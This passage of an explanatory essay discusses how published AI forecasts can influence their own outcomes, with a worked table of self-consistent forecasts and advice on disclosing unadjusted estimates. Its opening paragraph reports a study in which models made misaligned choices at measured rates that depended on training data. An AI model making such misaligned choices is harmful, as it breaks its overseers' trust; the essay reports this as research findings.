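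Documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through the further training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding such documents lowered average performance on seven standard ability tests by at most four percentage points. If these results hold for larger models, AI developers can address the problem by adding examples of aligned AI to their training data, and forecasters wouldn't have to make their scenarios more optimistic than they believe is warranted.

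### Whether to correct for influence

There can be a reason to ignore a forecast's influence when the forecast is a warning. In the self-defeating example, publishing the uncorrected forecast of 60% reduces the true chance to 42%, while publishing the correct forecast of 46% leaves it at 46%. If the event is a disaster, publishing the incorrect forecast does more good because it makes the disaster less likely. Boeken and colleagues point out that a correct forecast doesn't necessarily go with a desirable outcome.

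But the same argument supports much larger errors. Publishing 100% would reduce the chance further, to 30%, so a forecaster who judges a warning only by what it prevents has no reason to stop at 60%. Readers who notice will start to discount every number and react less, so the next warning would prevent less.

King and Mertens worry about the opposite case, in which the prediction comes true. They argue that self-fulfilling prophecies typically begin with a mistake about how the prediction relates to what it predicts. Nobody notices the mistake, as in their policing example, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the outcome. Calculating a fixed point corrects the mistake, because the forecaster has to write down how people will respond to the forecast. But it doesn't settle who is responsible, since a newspaper that picks 90% over 10% may have ruined a bank even though its forecast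 was honest.

Nobody knows the response curve for AI, or even which way it slopes, since the same predicted date may encourage investors to spend more and governments to slow development. But forecasters can work out how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose readers currently expect a 20% chance of some milestone, and a group privately estimates 30% if readers keep that expectation. The table shows which forecast would stay correct once published, depending on how strongly people react.

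| Effect on the true chance of each ten-point rise in the forecast | Forecast that stays correct |
|---|---|
| Up 5 points | 40% |
| Up 2.5 points | 33% |
| Up 1 point | 31% |
| None | 30% |
| Down 1 point | 29% |
| Down 2.5 points | 28% |
| Down 5 points | 27% |

The top row repeats the first worked example. An effect that strong would be remarkable for one group's forecast, although Moore's Law may have had one when a whole industry planned around it. For effects of one point in either direction, the correction is about one point, which is tiny compared with the differences between forecasters. If readers already expected 30%, the correct forecast would be 30% in every row, because they would have nothing new to react to.

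Influence matters most when a forecast surprises people who can act on it. The November update may have done this, since its dates surprised even its authors. But METR's report had come out first and had led many people to rethink their timelines, so some readers had already begun to expect the update's conclusions. The timing also makes the update's influence harder to measure. If a company slows down in 2027, it could be responding to METR, to the AI Futures Project or to its own data.

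A group that does adjust for influence should also publish the unadjusted number. Otherwise readers can't tell an honest correction from a figure shaded to calm or frighten people. In the example, the group could write, "Our estimate is 30%. We think reactions to this forecast could move the true chance by about a point either way." It could then name those reactions, such as a large investment or a new law, so readers can check whether any happened.
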